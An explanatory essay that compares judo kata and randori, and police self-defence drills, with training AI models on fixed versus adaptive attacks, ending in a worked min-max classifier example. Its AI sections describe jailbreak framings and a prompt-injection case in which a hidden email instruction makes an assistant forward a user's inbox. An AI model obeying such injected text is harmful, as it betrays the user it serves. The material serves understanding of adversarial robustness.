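# Fixed attack drills versus free sparring: does rehearsed defence hold against attackers who adapt?

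## Kata and randori, and their counterparts in AI security

Japanese martial arts such as judo teach defence by two methods. In kata ("form"), two partners work through a prearranged sequence of attack and response. In randori, or free practice, both partners attack, resist and counter as they like within safety rules. AI developers face a related choice when they train a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) to withstand people who try to misuse it. They can train it on a fixed collection of recorded attacks or against an attacker that keeps changing.

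A judo student has spent a year on the throwing forms. When her partner pushes her or strikes at her head, she throws him without hesitating, on the left side or the right. Then, in free practice, a different partner takes hold of her jacket, pushes as if to begin the sequence she knows, and sweeps her foot away as she steps back. She lands on her back because she has rehearsed responses only to the attacks in the forms, which did not include this one.

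She may have fallen because the forms taught her to answer only a handful of particular attacks, or because she needs a few weeks of free practice to bring out the sense of balance and timing they gave her. A developer whose model refuses every attack in a training collection has the same uncertainty when the model goes public. The model may have learned something general about attacks, or only how to refuse the ones in the collection.

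### A throw from nage-no-kata and a minute of randori

Nage-no-kata, the "forms of throwing", consists of fifteen throws in five groups of three. One partner, tori, does the throwing, and the other, uke, attacks and falls. The opening throw is uki-otoshi, the "floating drop". The partners take the standard grip, one hand on the other's sleeve and one on the lapel. Uke steps forward, pushing, and tori steps back, pulling a little as he goes. Uke's weight comes too far forward, so he steps again to recover, and tori retreats again. On uke's third step, tori breaks the rhythm by dropping onto his left knee and pulling, and uke goes over. According to a teaching guide on Edumaps, uke loses his balance because his steps stay normal while tori's get gradually longer, so the gap between them widens as tori pulls. The partners then repeat the throw left-handed.

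In kata, both partners know in advance who will attack, how many steps they will take and which throw will end the exchange. Uke, the partner being thrown, gives tori, the thrower, enough resistance to work against, but he will not let go, circle to the side or stop after the second step.

The form does depict a kind of learning. After his first fall, uke stops pushing and strikes down at the top of tori's head. After his second, he comes in more warily and braces his front leg. The judo teacher Linda Yiannakis, in *Inside Nage No Kata, A Guide for Doubtful Judoka*, reads this as the story of an attacker who learns from each defeat, which fits the choreography well. But tori knows in advance that uke will brace his leg and responds at the same point every time, so the student sees what an adapting opponent looks like without having to deal with one.

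A minute of randori is less orderly. The two bow and spend ten seconds fighting for grips. She reaches for his lapel, but he knocks her hand away and takes her sleeve. He taps her front foot, perhaps as a real attack, perhaps to see how she reacts, and she steps back. She turns in for a hip throw but gives up halfway when she feels him sink his weight. He taps the foot again, and she steps back with the same leg. His next tap is a feint. He is already turning as her weight shifts, and he throws her over his hip with twenty seconds left.

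Yiannakis uses the word "noise" for everything a student must do at once in such a minute: fight for grips, watch her own balance and search for openings. She argues that kata removes this noise, so that a student can see why a throw works before having to find it in a scramble. But kata also scripts the moment for the throw, so the student doesn't have to recognise it herself, which is most of the difficulty in randori.

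### What Kano wanted from each method

Jigoro Kano (1860–1938) founded judo's parent school, the Kodokan, in Tokyo in 1882. He described kata and randori on several occasions, in nearly the same words each time. In kata, Kano wrote in *Judo*, "each player knows beforehand exactly what his opponent is going to do." Randori takes place "under conditions of actual contest", and the players may use any technique as long as they do not hurt each other and they follow judo etiquette.

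The rule against hurting each other determines much of the curriculum. Randori includes throws, chokes, holds and joint locks. Punches, kicks and weapons stay in kata, because using them freely would injure people and prearranging the moves makes injury unlikely. Kata therefore preserves techniques that are too dangerous to practise at full force on a resisting partner, a purpose separate from preparing students for free practice.

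In his 1932 lecture *The Contribution of Judo to Education*, Kano argued that randori trains the mind more successfully than kata, though he allowed that kata could train it too. He argued that a player who cannot tell what is coming must stay ready for any sudden attack, and that this habit of readiness produces composure. He also thought that looking for the opponent's weak points exercises imagination and judgement. These are a founder's opinions about his own system, formed over decades of teaching, and he offered no measurements to support them.

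Kano's best-known account of how the methods fit together compares them to language. *Kata e judô* (Namba, 2024) quotes it at length in Portuguese translation. Learning kata is like learning grammar, Kano said, and randori is like writing. Writing well requires a sound grasp of grammar, but even a complete command of it is not enough. A student who skips kata may still pick up ways to attack and defend, but in Kano's view will never master the art.

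Kano seems to have taught randori before kata, although comparing kata to grammar can suggest the reverse. Leggett, who studied under one of Kano's chief pupils, reports in *Kata judo introduction first part* that the programme started with randori. Teachers explained principles as they came up, much as a language teacher explains grammar in the middle of a conversation, and formal kata training began after the student had made some progress. *Kata training for judo* (Callan and Bradic, 2018) describes a similar order in the school's history, with Kano concentrating on randori at the start and later seeing that his students needed a "grammar". In both accounts, kata was a supplement for people who were already sparring, and Kano did not offer it as a complete preparation for someone who had never faced a resisting opponent.

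In a memoir that Yiannakis quotes, Kano says that he devised the throwing forms, nage-no-kata, mainly to illustrate points to his students during breaks in randori, and that students who practised them grasped more quickly how to execute the throws. A recollection from 1927, which Jones and Hanon (2010) quote in *The Way of Kata in Kodokan Judo*, gives a more practical reason. The school had grown until it "became impossible to teach students individually", and Kano needed a way to teach many at once. The two reasons fit together well enough, since a teacher who can no longer correct each student individually can still stop the class and show everyone the same throw.

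According to *The Kōdōkan jūdō gokyō-no-waza* (De Crée, 2026), a history of judo's throwing syllabus, kata was the only teaching aid Kano's assistants had as student numbers grew. It helped them so little that in 1895 Kano and his senior students drew up a graded list of 42 throws. De Crée thinks a beginner learns more from a single throw, broken into parts and explained, than from the full nage-no-kata with all its walking and attacking.

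*A study of Jigoro Kano's strategies on the popularization of kata* (Kiryu, Murata and Todo, 2012) found that judoka had neglected kata ever since the founding of the Kodokan, despite Kano's efforts to make it popular. Emanuela Pierantozzi, twice world champion, never studied it during her competitive career. In a statement printed in *Judo and kata teaching* (Calmet, Pierantozzi and colleagues, 2024), she calls stereotyped sequences the opposite of what a competitor needs, since surprising an opponent requires being unpredictable: "The combatant trains for adaptability, not perfection." But Yiannakis lists champions, including Masahiko Kimura, who credited kata with much of their success. Champions are a poor sample because they all did a great deal of randori, whatever they thought of kata. Experiments on ordinary learners are more useful.

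### Where free practice came from

De Crée traces randori to the two schools of jujutsu, the older unarmed fighting art, in which Kano had trained, and is emphatic that Kano did not invent it. One school, Tenjin Shin'yo-ryu, already used the word, though mostly for practising isolated throws and holds apart from kata, its main practice. The other, Kito-ryu, had two looser exercises alongside its kata, nokori-ai and midare-geiko. "Midare" and the "ran" in randori are two readings of the same character, which means disorder.

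Nokori-ai seems to have begun as a small change to the rules of kata. Kito-ryu students mostly practised throws, because they trained as though in armour, against which strikes do little. Yoshiaki Todo, in Budo World's *Kanō Jigorō*, explains that the receiver did not have to yield if the thrower's technique failed, and could attack if the thrower was weak. The thrower therefore could not succeed just by performing the steps in order, and had to unbalance the receiver. The sequence was still prearranged, but its ending was open, and free practice grew out of that.

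Kano recalled telling his Kito-ryu teacher, Iikubo, what he had worked out about breaking an opponent's balance before applying a technique. Iikubo agreed, said he had nothing left to teach him, and stopped doing randori with him. But Iikubo kept teaching him kata, and in the recollection that De Crée translates, Kano says he gained a lot from those lessons.

It is harder to establish what happened to schools that practised only kata. Kenji Tomiki, a judo and aikido teacher, describes a decline. He writes that kata made up 99 per cent of practice in the old schools. Because each form answered one attack and the possible attacks were unlimited, the forms multiplied, and Tenjin Shin'yo-ryu had 124 of them. Students could still test their ability in violent challenge matches, but the authorities suppressed these from about the middle of the Edo period (1603–1868). By Tomiki's account, technique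 then weakened, and teachers invented free practice in jujutsu and bamboo swords in fencing to restore the test. His account is plausible, but it also supports his own proposal, since he spent decades trying to introduce free practice into aikido.

A tournament at the Tokyo police headquarters in 1885 looks most like a trial of the two methods. Kano's students reportedly dominated the Yoshin-ryu jujutsu school there, and Kosuke Nagaki (1998) credits the quick footwork they had developed in randori. But Nagaki concedes that nobody knows the rules of these matches, and that the rules may well have resembled the Kodokan's own, which would have favoured its students. Leggett also names Yoshin-ryu first among the schools that had taken up randori before 1868. The losers therefore probably sparred too, so the result cannot show what sparring adds to kata.

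Free practice also has a weakness, which Kano came to see late in life. In a complaint published in June 1937 and translated in EJU's *Working Translation of Jigoro Kano* (2020), he wrote that randori had drifted away from real fighting. Because nobody in the training hall ever struck a blow or drew a knife, players had taken to standing with legs apart, hips low and head forward. That posture is good for stopping a throw but makes it hard to escape quickly from anything else. Kano planned a special class to correct it and wanted referees to issue warnings. Tomiki records that Kano had spoken ten years earlier of a future randori that would include strikes, but he never managed to create it. His players had adapted very well to opponents who fought freely within rules that excluded the attacks preserved in kata.

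### Attacks on language models

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a nerve agent. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. A user might present the request as fiction, or split it across several innocent-looking messages.

In a prompt injection the user may be innocent, because the attack is in material that the model reads on the user's behalf. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the assistant forwards it, the injection has worked, because it has diverted the model from the user's task.

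Adversarial training means training a model on attacks so that it learns to respond correctly to them. The developer can draw the attacks from a fixed attack set, which is recorded beforehand and does not change when the defence changes. This is the counterpart of kata. The developer can also use co-training, in which a second model attacks the first and both keep learning. This is closer to randori.

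Researchers report an attack success rate, the share of cases in which the attacker gets the forbidden result. A case can be either a single attempt or a goal that the attacker may attempt many times. If an attacker tries each of ten forbidden goals ten times and succeeds once on each, the success rate is 10 per cent when counted by attempts and 100 per cent when counted by goals. A reader who does not know which was counted can misjudge how safe the model is.

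Robustness is how well a defence holds against the strongest attack available within stated limits, rather than against the average one. A model that stops 99 attacks out of 100 does well on average, but it is not robust if the remaining attack works every time, because anyone who finds that attack doesn't need the others. The stated limits, such as how many tries the attacker gets or whether he can inspect the model's internal workings, matter as much as the attack. Kano's low-crouching players were robust under the rules of randori but were easy targets for an attacker with a knife.

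### Three kinds of opponent

"An attack that the defender has not seen before" covers opponents of very different strength, and it helps to give them names.

A repeating attacker uses an attack that the defender already knows. Uke does this in nage-no-kata, and so does a tester who tests a model with the recorded jailbreaks that its developer used in training. Success shows that the defender has learned the material, which matters because many real attackers copy what they find on the internet.

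A varying attacker uses attacks that differ from the ones in training, and may use many strange ones, but does not adapt them to the defender's behaviour. In judo, this could be a visitor from another club who tries a dozen favourite throws in whatever order comes to mind. For a language model, the equivalent is a set of jailbreaks that its developer held back from training, or a program that rewords old ones at random.

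An adaptive attacker watches a particular defence and revises the attack to defeat it. If the model refuses a request framed as fiction but refuses less firmly when the same request is framed as a chemistry exercise, the attacker improves the chemistry version. Even an attacker who makes only five attempts is adaptive if each builds on the failure of the one before. A varying attacker doesn't use this feedback, and could write a million different attacks before anyone looked at the defence.

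An adaptive attack can also become a fixed one. Someone may have spent days finding a jailbreak against last year's model, adapting at every step. Once a developer records that jailbreak and adds it to a training set, it is scripted, like uke's attacks in kata.

Randori partners usually fall between the varying attacker and the adaptive one. Kano told students to find out their opponent's strong and weak points, and the partner who noticed which leg she stepped back with was doing that. A regular partner who has had months to study her habits comes even closer to the adaptive attacker. But he also has to practise his own throws and keep his balance, and he gets only a few real chances before the bout ends. Someone attacking an AI system can often attack the same defence thousands of times and keep whatever works.

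## What prearranged drills teach people, tested in resisted encounters

A police officer is talking to a man on his doorstep when he reaches behind his back with his right hand and pulls out a knife. To defend herself, she has to do five things. She has to notice that his hand has moved, and identify that he is holding a knife rather than a phone and stabbing at her stomach rather than slashing at her face. She has to choose a response, such as backing away, drawing her pistol or seizing his arm. She has to time it, because if she reaches for his arm too early the knife will cut her. Then she has to carry it out while he tries to stop her.

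In a gym, the same officer is told to work with a partner. He will stab at her stomach with a rubber knife in his right hand, and she will step left, catch his wrist and turn it. She no longer has to notice the attack, because she is already watching the knife, and the instructor has told her what is coming and how to respond. She still practises some timing, but her partner stabs from an agreed distance in a steady rhythm, and after five repetitions she can feel the next one coming. She mostly practises execution, against a man who leaves his arm where she can reach it. She gets perhaps forty repetitions in a quarter of an hour, while an hour of free sparring might not give her that particular stab once.

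An instructor can put the missing parts back one at a time. Calmet and colleagues distinguish a fully cooperative partner from a partly cooperative one, who starts an attack the defender does not expect. If the partner may stab, slash or grab, the officer again has to identify the attack and choose a response, though there are only three possible attacks. If he may also wait as long as he likes, she has to notice when the attack begins. If he may pull his arm back as well, the drill is close to sparring.

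Instructors often test a drill's success only on the part it exercised. Tactical Science's *29 Steps or 3 Outcomes?*, a blog post on police training, describes experiments at three American police academies, which O'Neill and colleagues published in 2019. The researchers broke each technique into between 12 and 31 small steps and checked on video whether cadets performed them. Scores rose steeply after training, then declined over the following weeks. The blogger objects that only three results matter when an officer takes a gun from someone: she doesn't get shot, she ends up with the gun, and she controls the suspect. A cadet who performs all 29 steps on a cooperative partner has shown that she can execute the technique, but she hasn't been tested on whether she can achieve those results against someone who resists.

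Each academy also taught more than a hundred tactics, most of them for an hour or less. The old jujutsu schools had the same difficulty as their lists of forms kept growing.

### Keeping the cues and decisions of the real task

Representative learning design is a theory in sports science about which kinds of practice carry over to the real task. Under this theory, coaches should design practice to keep the cues that the performer will have to act on in the real task and the decisions she will have to make. Pinder, Davids and colleagues (2011), in *Representative Learning Design and Functionality of Research and Practice in Sport*, took the idea from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who was writing about experiments. Brunswik objected that psychologists tested people in convenient artificial situations and then drew conclusions about ordinary life. He wanted them to sample their test situations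 from the situations they meant to draw conclusions about.

A skilled movement depends on the signal that triggers it. Maloney, Renshaw and colleagues (2018), in *Taekwondo Fighting in Training Does Not Simulate the Affective and Cognitive Demands*, give the example of cricketers, who move differently when batting against a bowling machine than against a human bowler. A batter can get information from a bowler's run-up and arm before the ball is released, but not from a machine. The batter who trains on the machine practises hitting a ball, but he learns to start his swing from a signal that does not occur in a match.

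"Action fidelity" is the resemblance between someone's behaviour in practice and in the real task, and researchers can measure it by filming both. It is only indirect evidence of transfer, meaning improvement that persists against attacks or in settings the trainee did not meet in training. Low fidelity is a warning that the practice may not carry over, but researchers still have to test whether it does. Boxers, for example, have good reasons to skip rope even though it looks nothing like boxing.

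*Complex Motor Learning and Police Training* (Staller and Körner, 2019) quotes a review saying that police trainers generally agree recruits should first learn the fundamentals in small pieces, and face demanding situations only once they are proficient. An instructor quoted in *Police Training in Practice*, a survey of European police forces, teaches an arrest technique this way, adding a little stress at the end to see what has stuck. He acknowledges the method's weakness, which is that a suspect outside training "may move a little."

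Everyone in this dispute agrees that recruits should face resistance at some point. They disagree about whether recruits who have learned a movement without its cue can easily attach the cue later. If so, drills are an efficient way to begin, but if recruits have to learn the movement again once the suspect starts moving, much of the time they spent on drills was wasted.

### Twenty recruits and a knife

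Koerner, Staller and Kecke (2020), in *There must be an ideal solution…*, tested the two theories against each other. They assigned 20 German police recruits, 15 men and 5 women, to one of two kinds of knife defence training, each lasting three weeks. One group learned set techniques, as is traditional. The other worked on the problem of surviving a knife attack, with principles and aims to guide them but no techniques to copy. The researchers tested everyone against different types of knife attack before the training, straight after it, and eight weeks later.

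At the eight-week test, the recruits who had learned techniques solved 55.6 per cent of the attacks, while those who had worked on the problem solved 81.8 per cent. The problem-trained recruits were also hit less often (p = 0.029) and solved the attacks faster (p = 0.044). A p-value of 0.029 means that a gap at least this large would turn up about three times in a hundred if the type of training made no difference.

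The result is more interesting because the final test came after a delay. People often perform well on the day they practise a drill, but an officer needs her knife defence to work months later. The test also used several types of attack, so the recruits had to do more than repeat one rehearsed response.

But 20 people is a very small sample. The percentages fit five successes out of nine in the technique group and nine out of eleven in the problem group. If two more of the technique-trained recruits had succeeded, the rates would have been nearly equal, at 78 and 82 per cent. Even if the two methods were equally good, chance would put the problem group at least this far ahead about one time in five. The results for hits and speed are firmer, but both p-values are just under the conventional limit of 0.05, in a study that measured several things at three points in time. The researchers weren't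 neutral either, since Staller, Bertram and Körner (2017) had argued for moving police training in this direction before the trial. The result may still be right, but somebody else should repeat the trial with a couple of hundred recruits.

In interviews, the recruits in the problem group said they felt competent but also considerably uncertain, because nobody had given them a technique to rely on. The paper's title is presumably one recruit's complaint about this. It's hard to say how much the uncertainty matters. It did not visibly slow the recruits down, since they were the faster group, and some doubt about one's ability to take a knife off somebody may be worth having. Confidence is also a poor guide to performance, since the American cadets reported feeling confident even when their measured performance was modest. But recruits who distrust their training may stop practising it, and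 eight weeks is too short to find out whether they do.

### Six weeks of drills in a Dutch gym

*Training for the job* (2019) followed 27 trainee prison officers in the Netherlands through their standard self-defence course. The course had 16 three-hour sessions over six weeks, mostly in a gym hall, where the trainees wore sports clothes and no shoes. They usually worked in pairs, practising one isolated skill step by step before moving on to the next, and covered three or four skills in a session. Role-plays took up a small part of the course, mainly in its second half.

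The researchers tested the trainees in an empty prison wing, in uniform, with handcuffs and an alarm on their belts. An actor played the prisoner. A trainee might be told only that a prisoner was playing table tennis and that recreation time was over. He did not know whether the prisoner would grab his shirt, attack him with a pen or just shout. One scenario included no physical attack, so that trainees could not assume there would be one. Each trainee took the tests before the course, halfway through and at the end, with the scenario details changed each time. Three experienced instructors then scored the videos from 1 to 7 without knowing which test they were watching. Scores below 4 counted as insufficient.

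Performance improved over the course on eight of the nine skills, the baton being the exception. The final marks were still poor:

| Skill | Median mark at the end (out of 7) | Trainees below standard |
|---|---|---|
| Fending off a grab | 5.0 | under 30% |
| Keeping a safe distance | 5.0 | under 30% |
| Staying aware of dangers in the room | 4.5 | under 30% |
| Restraining a prisoner with a colleague | 4.0 | 35% |
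| Getting to safety and raising the alarm | 4.0 | 38% |
| Striking, punching and kicking | 4.0 | 44% |
| Handcuffing | 3.5 | 50% |
| Using the baton | 3.5 | 50% |
| Removing handcuffs | 2.0 | 73% |

The share of trainees who remained below standard ranged from 4 per cent on the best skill to 73 per cent on the worst. The study had no comparison group, so these results cannot show whether isolated drills were to blame, although *Training for the job* leans towards that conclusion. A course full of realistic scenarios might have produced the same or worse marks after 48 hours.

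Trainees did rather well against a sudden grab and worst at taking off a pair of handcuffs, which is about as close to a fixed procedure as prison work gets. These marks don't fit the explanation that drills fail because they leave out noticing and choosing, since trainees should then have done worst against surprise attacks. On six of the nine skills, the measurable improvement came in the first three weeks, when role-plays were rare, and there was no detectable gain in the second half of the course. Some of the early gain may have come from doing the scenarios a second time. Still, trainees who had only practised isolated skills did better in the empty prison wing than they had before.

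The marks are rough because the instructors agreed only moderately on them, and hardly at all on fending off a grab, so the good result for that skill is the least reliable in the table. Because the actors wore no padding, the researchers told them to cooperate as soon as a trainee made physical contact, and stopped the scene at that point. Trainees said afterwards that they were unsure how hard they could hit. The test therefore restored most of what a drill removes from the start of an attack but, like a drill, involved no resistance after contact.

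### Training the moments before contact

In a crossover trial, every participant goes through both kinds of training, so researchers can compare each person's progress under one with their progress under the other. Renden, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2017) ran one with police officers, reported in *Effects of reflex-based self-defence training on police performance*. In the regular police course, officers practised arrest and self-defence skills. In the reflex-based course, they learned to turn automatic reactions to a lunge, such as flinching, into useful movements. They also practised whole violent situations from the first words onwards. The researchers tested the officers in six realistic scenarios before and after each course.

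The officers improved after the reflex-based course but not after the regular one. They got better at communicating, staying alert, scanning the area, being assertive, using proportionate force and controlling the suspect. Several of these skills apply before any physical contact, a stage the knife drill in the gym leaves out.

The result supports representative learning design, but the reflex-based course taught different movements as well as teaching them inside complete situations. Movements built on a flinch may be easier to perform under attack, in which case drilling them in pairs might have worked too. The reflex-based course also resembled the tests more closely than the regular course did. Advocates of representative practice would reply that it should, because the tests resembled police work. That is reasonable if the scenarios do resemble police work, but researchers in trials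 of this kind don't observe officers on the street to check.

Trainers can also work on noticing and identifying more directly. *Blended police firearms training improves performance in shoot/don't shoot scenarios* compared two courses for police cadets. The control course, like traditional firearms training, concentrated on weapon handling and the trade-off between speed and accuracy. The other course taught cadets what to expect when they enter a scene, where to look and what to attend to, and it improved their decisions about whether to shoot. It also used a more modern teaching style and a longer introductory video (18 minutes instead of 12), so the content may not explain all of the improvement. But the result fits the idea that people can handle a weapon competently and still need separate practice in seeing what is in front of them.

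### Adding stress to the same exercises

An experiment with 84 German police officers and recruits compared knife-defence training with and without added stress, which comes close to testing whether drills fall short because they are too calm. Everyone received four four-hour sessions with the same exercises. For 51 of them, the instructors added time pressure, uncertainty, people watching and judging, and the prospect of something unpleasant. The other 33 trained without these stressors. Before and after the course, each officer faced a staged incident in which a suspect drew a knife from behind his back and stabbed at the officer's stomach.

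Both groups improved by about one point on a five-point scale, and the raters' estimate of participants' chances of survival rose by 28 per cent on average. The added stress made no detectable difference, although the people who trained under it reported more stress and mental effort.

This counts against the idea that unpleasantness makes realistic training work. It is less relevant to prearranged attacks, because both groups did the same exercises, which were already varied. The comparison was also weaker than the number of participants suggests, because the main analysis included performance data from only 50 people, 14 of them from the calmer group. Even that group reported as much stress as officers in other studies had reported during deliberate pressure training. The skill was also new to nearly everyone. The researchers suggest that pressure may begin to help only once trainees reach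 a certain level of skill, which would support the instructors who want to teach the fundamentals first.

### When sparring partners know each other too well

Maloney and colleagues found that even sparring, in which a partner moves, resists and hides his intentions, can fail to represent real competition. They filmed ten fighters from Australia's national taekwondo team, several of them Olympians, in two fights each. One was ordinary sparring against a team-mate at a training camp. The other was a simulated competition against a visiting foreign team, with a crowd, professional referees and prizes. Both fights had the same rules, scoring equipment and length, and the fighters were told to win both.

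In competition the fighters threw 67.4 kicks on average, against 55.8 in sparring. They also stood closer together, most often 177 centimetres apart in competition and 187 in sparring, and ten centimetres can decide whether a kick reaches. Their movements around the mat were harder to predict in competition. Their heart rate was 129 beats a minute just before the competitive fight and 116 before sparring, and they rated the competition as much more mentally demanding.

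The interviews suggest one reason for the difference. Watching his sparring bout on video, a fighter explained that his team-mate would do something stupid if pushed backwards, saying, "I know his game and what he's trying to do." Against a foreign opponent, a fighter made a move that normally forces people to retreat, saw that it hadn't worked, and had to figure out what was happening mid-bout. Two people who spar every week gradually learn each other's attacks, so their free practice becomes somewhat more like kata, although nobody has prearranged the attacks.

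These findings describe how the fighters behaved. Maloney and colleagues did not test whether sparring that was more like competition would have made them better competitors. The sparring always came before the competition, and the opponent, crowd, referees and prizes all changed together, so we can't tell which of these differences mattered. Given the German result, a coach might try sparring evenings between clubs, which would provide unfamiliar opponents fairly cheaply, before spending money on a crowd.

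Kano's complaint about his players' low, wide stance illustrates another way that rules limit sparring. Their practice preserved the cues and decisions of a judo bout, so it was representative training for winning bouts, but not necessarily for defending themselves in the street.

### The case for starting with drills

A judo beginner needs to learn how to fall before anybody throws her without warning. This is the least controversial argument for prearranged practice, and no experiment is likely to test skipping this step. When a partner throws her gently, to a side agreed beforehand, she has enough attention to spare to learn to slap the mat and tuck in her chin.

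Most of the evidence on beginners who are in no danger comes from ball games. In *The Effectiveness of Linear and Nonlinear Pedagogical Approaches in Team-Invasion Ball Sports*, Bromilow, Milne and colleagues (2025) searched 7,450 records and found nine studies that properly compared drills with game-like practice in sports such as football and hockey. On technical skills like passing and dribbling, most results showed no significant difference between the methods, and 34 per cent favoured game-like practice. On tactical skills, meaning what to do and when, game-like practice did better on 66 per cent of the results. This was the minimum the reviewers had set for calling a method better, and only four studies had measured tactics. The reviewers also doubted whether some of the tests were much like a game.

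This split is roughly what one would expect from the five parts of a defence. Drills exercise execution, and they appear to train it about as well as other methods do. They don't exercise choosing what to do, and people who learn by drills seem to choose less well. The percentages can't safely be applied to fighting, where a bad choice has worse consequences than losing the ball, but the direction is the same as in the knife study.

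In a recent handball experiment, complete beginners got better at handling the ball whether they learned through drills or games, so a teacher who starts with drills is not wasting their time. For *Precision or adaptability?*, Espoz-Lazo, Rahmati Arani and colleagues (2025) taught 23 university students who had never played handball. Over ten sessions, 11 students did progressive drills and 12 played modified games. The researchers conclude that drills gave greater gains in precise passing and shooting, while games gave greater gains in decision-making. The averages don't really support the claim about passing and shooting. The drill group was already more accurate before the training began. The games group improved more at shooting, by 4.0 points against 2.3 from a standing position and by 5.5 against 3.5 when jumping. In passing accuracy, the drill group gained 3.6 points and the games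 group 3.1, a difference well within what chance would produce in groups this small.

Dangerous techniques are harder to test, and Kano's reason for keeping strikes and weapons in kata still holds. Even the experiments on police and prison officers had to compromise for safety. The Dutch actors gave in at the first touch, and the German officers carried padded batons and pistols that fired coloured soap. Researchers can measure how people cope with a safe imitation of a dangerous attack, but some techniques are too dangerous even to imitate at speed. Prearranged practice may be the only way to train these, and the same danger prevents anyone from testing whether it works.

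### No direct trial of kata against randori

No published experiment appears to have compared judo kata with randori directly. A simple design would have one group of beginners practise only kata for several months while another spent the same hours on randori, then test both against strangers who attacked as they liked. It would be hard to find a club willing to keep half its beginners from sparring for that long.

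At the University of Montpellier, Calmet and colleagues reversed the usual order of teaching a judo form. They asked 38 students who knew nage-no-kata but not gonosen-no-kata, a form made up of counterattacks, to invent their own series of attacks and counters before seeing the official one. Over four hours of classes, the students produced 95 series, in which 231 attacks and 47 counters matched those in the official form. The researchers conclude that free exploration can come before formal instruction. They recorded which techniques the students chose but did not test whether the counters worked on an opponent who was trying to win.

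The closest thing to a proper trial comes from Brazilian jiu-jitsu, a grappling art descended from judo and fought mostly on the ground. In *Comparison of traditional and ecological dynamical training approaches in Brazilian Jiu-Jitsu*, Giardullo, Ceruso and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 60 athletes into two groups of 30, who trained four times a week for eight weeks under the same instructors. One group repeated techniques the coach had demonstrated, in fixed sequences on a cooperative partner. The other group worked on problems, such as escaping a position within 20 seconds or pinning a partner without using one arm. Their partners were passive at first and resisted more over the weeks, and the coach gave few instructions.

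The athletes who trained on problems improved more than the drill group on everything the researchers measured. Their reaction time fell from 428 to 362 milliseconds, while the drill group's fell from 431 to 402. The rate at which they built up force rose by 15 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the drill group. They also found training less distressing than before, while the drill group did not.

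None of these measurements involved an opponent. In the reaction test, the athletes touched whichever of three small lamps had just lit up, and in the force test they pulled on a fixed bar. A grappler who reaches a lamp a few hundredths of a second sooner may also grip a sleeve sooner, but the test didn't include feints. The trial also didn't separate drills from free practice. The drill group ended each session with 20 to 30 minutes of conditioned exercises and free sparring, so both groups spent eight weeks grappling with partners who fought back.

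## Why a defence fitted to recorded attacks can fail when the attack is recomputed

Both groups in the jiu-jitsu trial sparred, so the trial could not isolate the effect of fixed drills. Image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return a label such as "cat", are easier to study. Researchers can train one copy on recorded attacks and another on attacks that they recalculate as it learns, then test both against attacks of any strength. The usual attack changes every pixel of a picture so slightly that a person barely notices, yet the classifier returns the wrong label.

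### Two training objectives

A training objective is the quantity that training tries to make small. For a fixed attack set, it is the average loss over the recorded attacks:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. There are n training examples, numbered by i. Each xᵢ is an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and yᵢ is its correct label. The attacker's change to that input is δᵢ, so xᵢ + δᵢ is the attacked input. The loss L is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability and close to zero when that probability is close to one. Σᵢ adds up the losses, and dividing by n gives the average. Each δᵢ stays fixed as θ changes.

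Min-max training replaces the recorded change with the worst one available:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ max over δ in S of L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)

The allowed set S contains every change the attacker may make, such as every way of shifting each pixel by up to 3 per cent of the brightness range. For each picture, the maximum selects the change in S that gives the current model the highest loss. This change depends on θ, so training has to find it again whenever the model changes. The attacker here is a calculation rather than a second model that learns.

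Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built their method on this formula, which they trace to work the statistician Abraham Wald published from 1939 onwards. The formula is appealing because a loss close to zero under the worst allowed change guarantees that no allowed attack can succeed on those pictures, including attacks nobody has thought of. A low loss on a fixed attack set gives this guarantee only for the recorded changes.

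### A classifier with two weights

Take a classifier that looks at just two numbers. It multiplies each by a weight and adds the results to get a score, w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its answer is "positive" if the score is above zero and "negative" if it is below. The point x = (2, 1) belongs to the positive class, and an attacker may shift each coordinate up or down by as much as 1.8. (If the negative class has a mirror-image point at (−2, −1), the same sums apply to it with the signs reversed.)

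The first model has w = (1, 1) and gives x a score of 3. The attacker does best by lowering both coordinates by 1.8, which moves the point to (0.2, −0.8) and the score to −0.6. The developer records the attacked point, labels it positive and retrains. One possible result is w = (2, −1), which scores 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 on the recorded point, so the retrained model classifies the whole attack set correctly. But its second weight is now negative, so the attacker can reduce the score by raising the second coordinate instead of lowering it. The recomputed attack is (0.2, 2.8), which scores 0.4 − 2.8 = −2.4.

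Retraining could also have produced w = (1, 0), which scores 0.2 on the recorded point. This classifier's score is the first coordinate, so no allowed shift by the attacker can lower it below 2 − 1.8 = 0.2.

There is a formula for the worst case, so nobody has to try all the shifts. A shift of (δ₁, δ₂) changes the score by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂, and the attacker can choose the two parts separately. If w₁ is positive he sets δ₁ to −1.8, and if it is negative he sets δ₁ to +1.8. Either way the score falls by 1.8 times the size of w₁, ignoring its sign. The same goes for w₂. Writing ‖w‖₁ for the sum of the sizes of the weights, the worst-case score is

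w·x − 1.8‖w‖₁

Multiplying both weights by ten would multiply every score by ten without changing a single answer. To compare classifiers fairly, we therefore divide by ‖w‖₁:

| Weights | Score on x | Score on recorded attack | Worst-case score | Worst case divided by ‖w‖₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), original | 3 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| (2, −1), retrained | 3 | 1.2 | −2.4 | −0.8 |
| (1, 0), retrained | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

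The last column reflects how far an attacker must shift each coordinate to bring a classifier's score down to zero. Against the original classifier he needs a shift of 1.5, which is 0.3 less than he is allowed. Against w = (2, −1) he needs only 1.0, so retraining on the recorded attack has made the classifier easier to fool. Against w = (1, 0) he needs 2.0, which is more than he is allowed.

Both retrained classifiers label the recorded attack correctly, so the developer cannot use that result to choose between them. Choosing the one with the larger margin on the recorded attack would select the wrong classifier, w = (2, −1), whose margin is 0.4 against the other's 0.2 (after dividing by ‖w‖₁).

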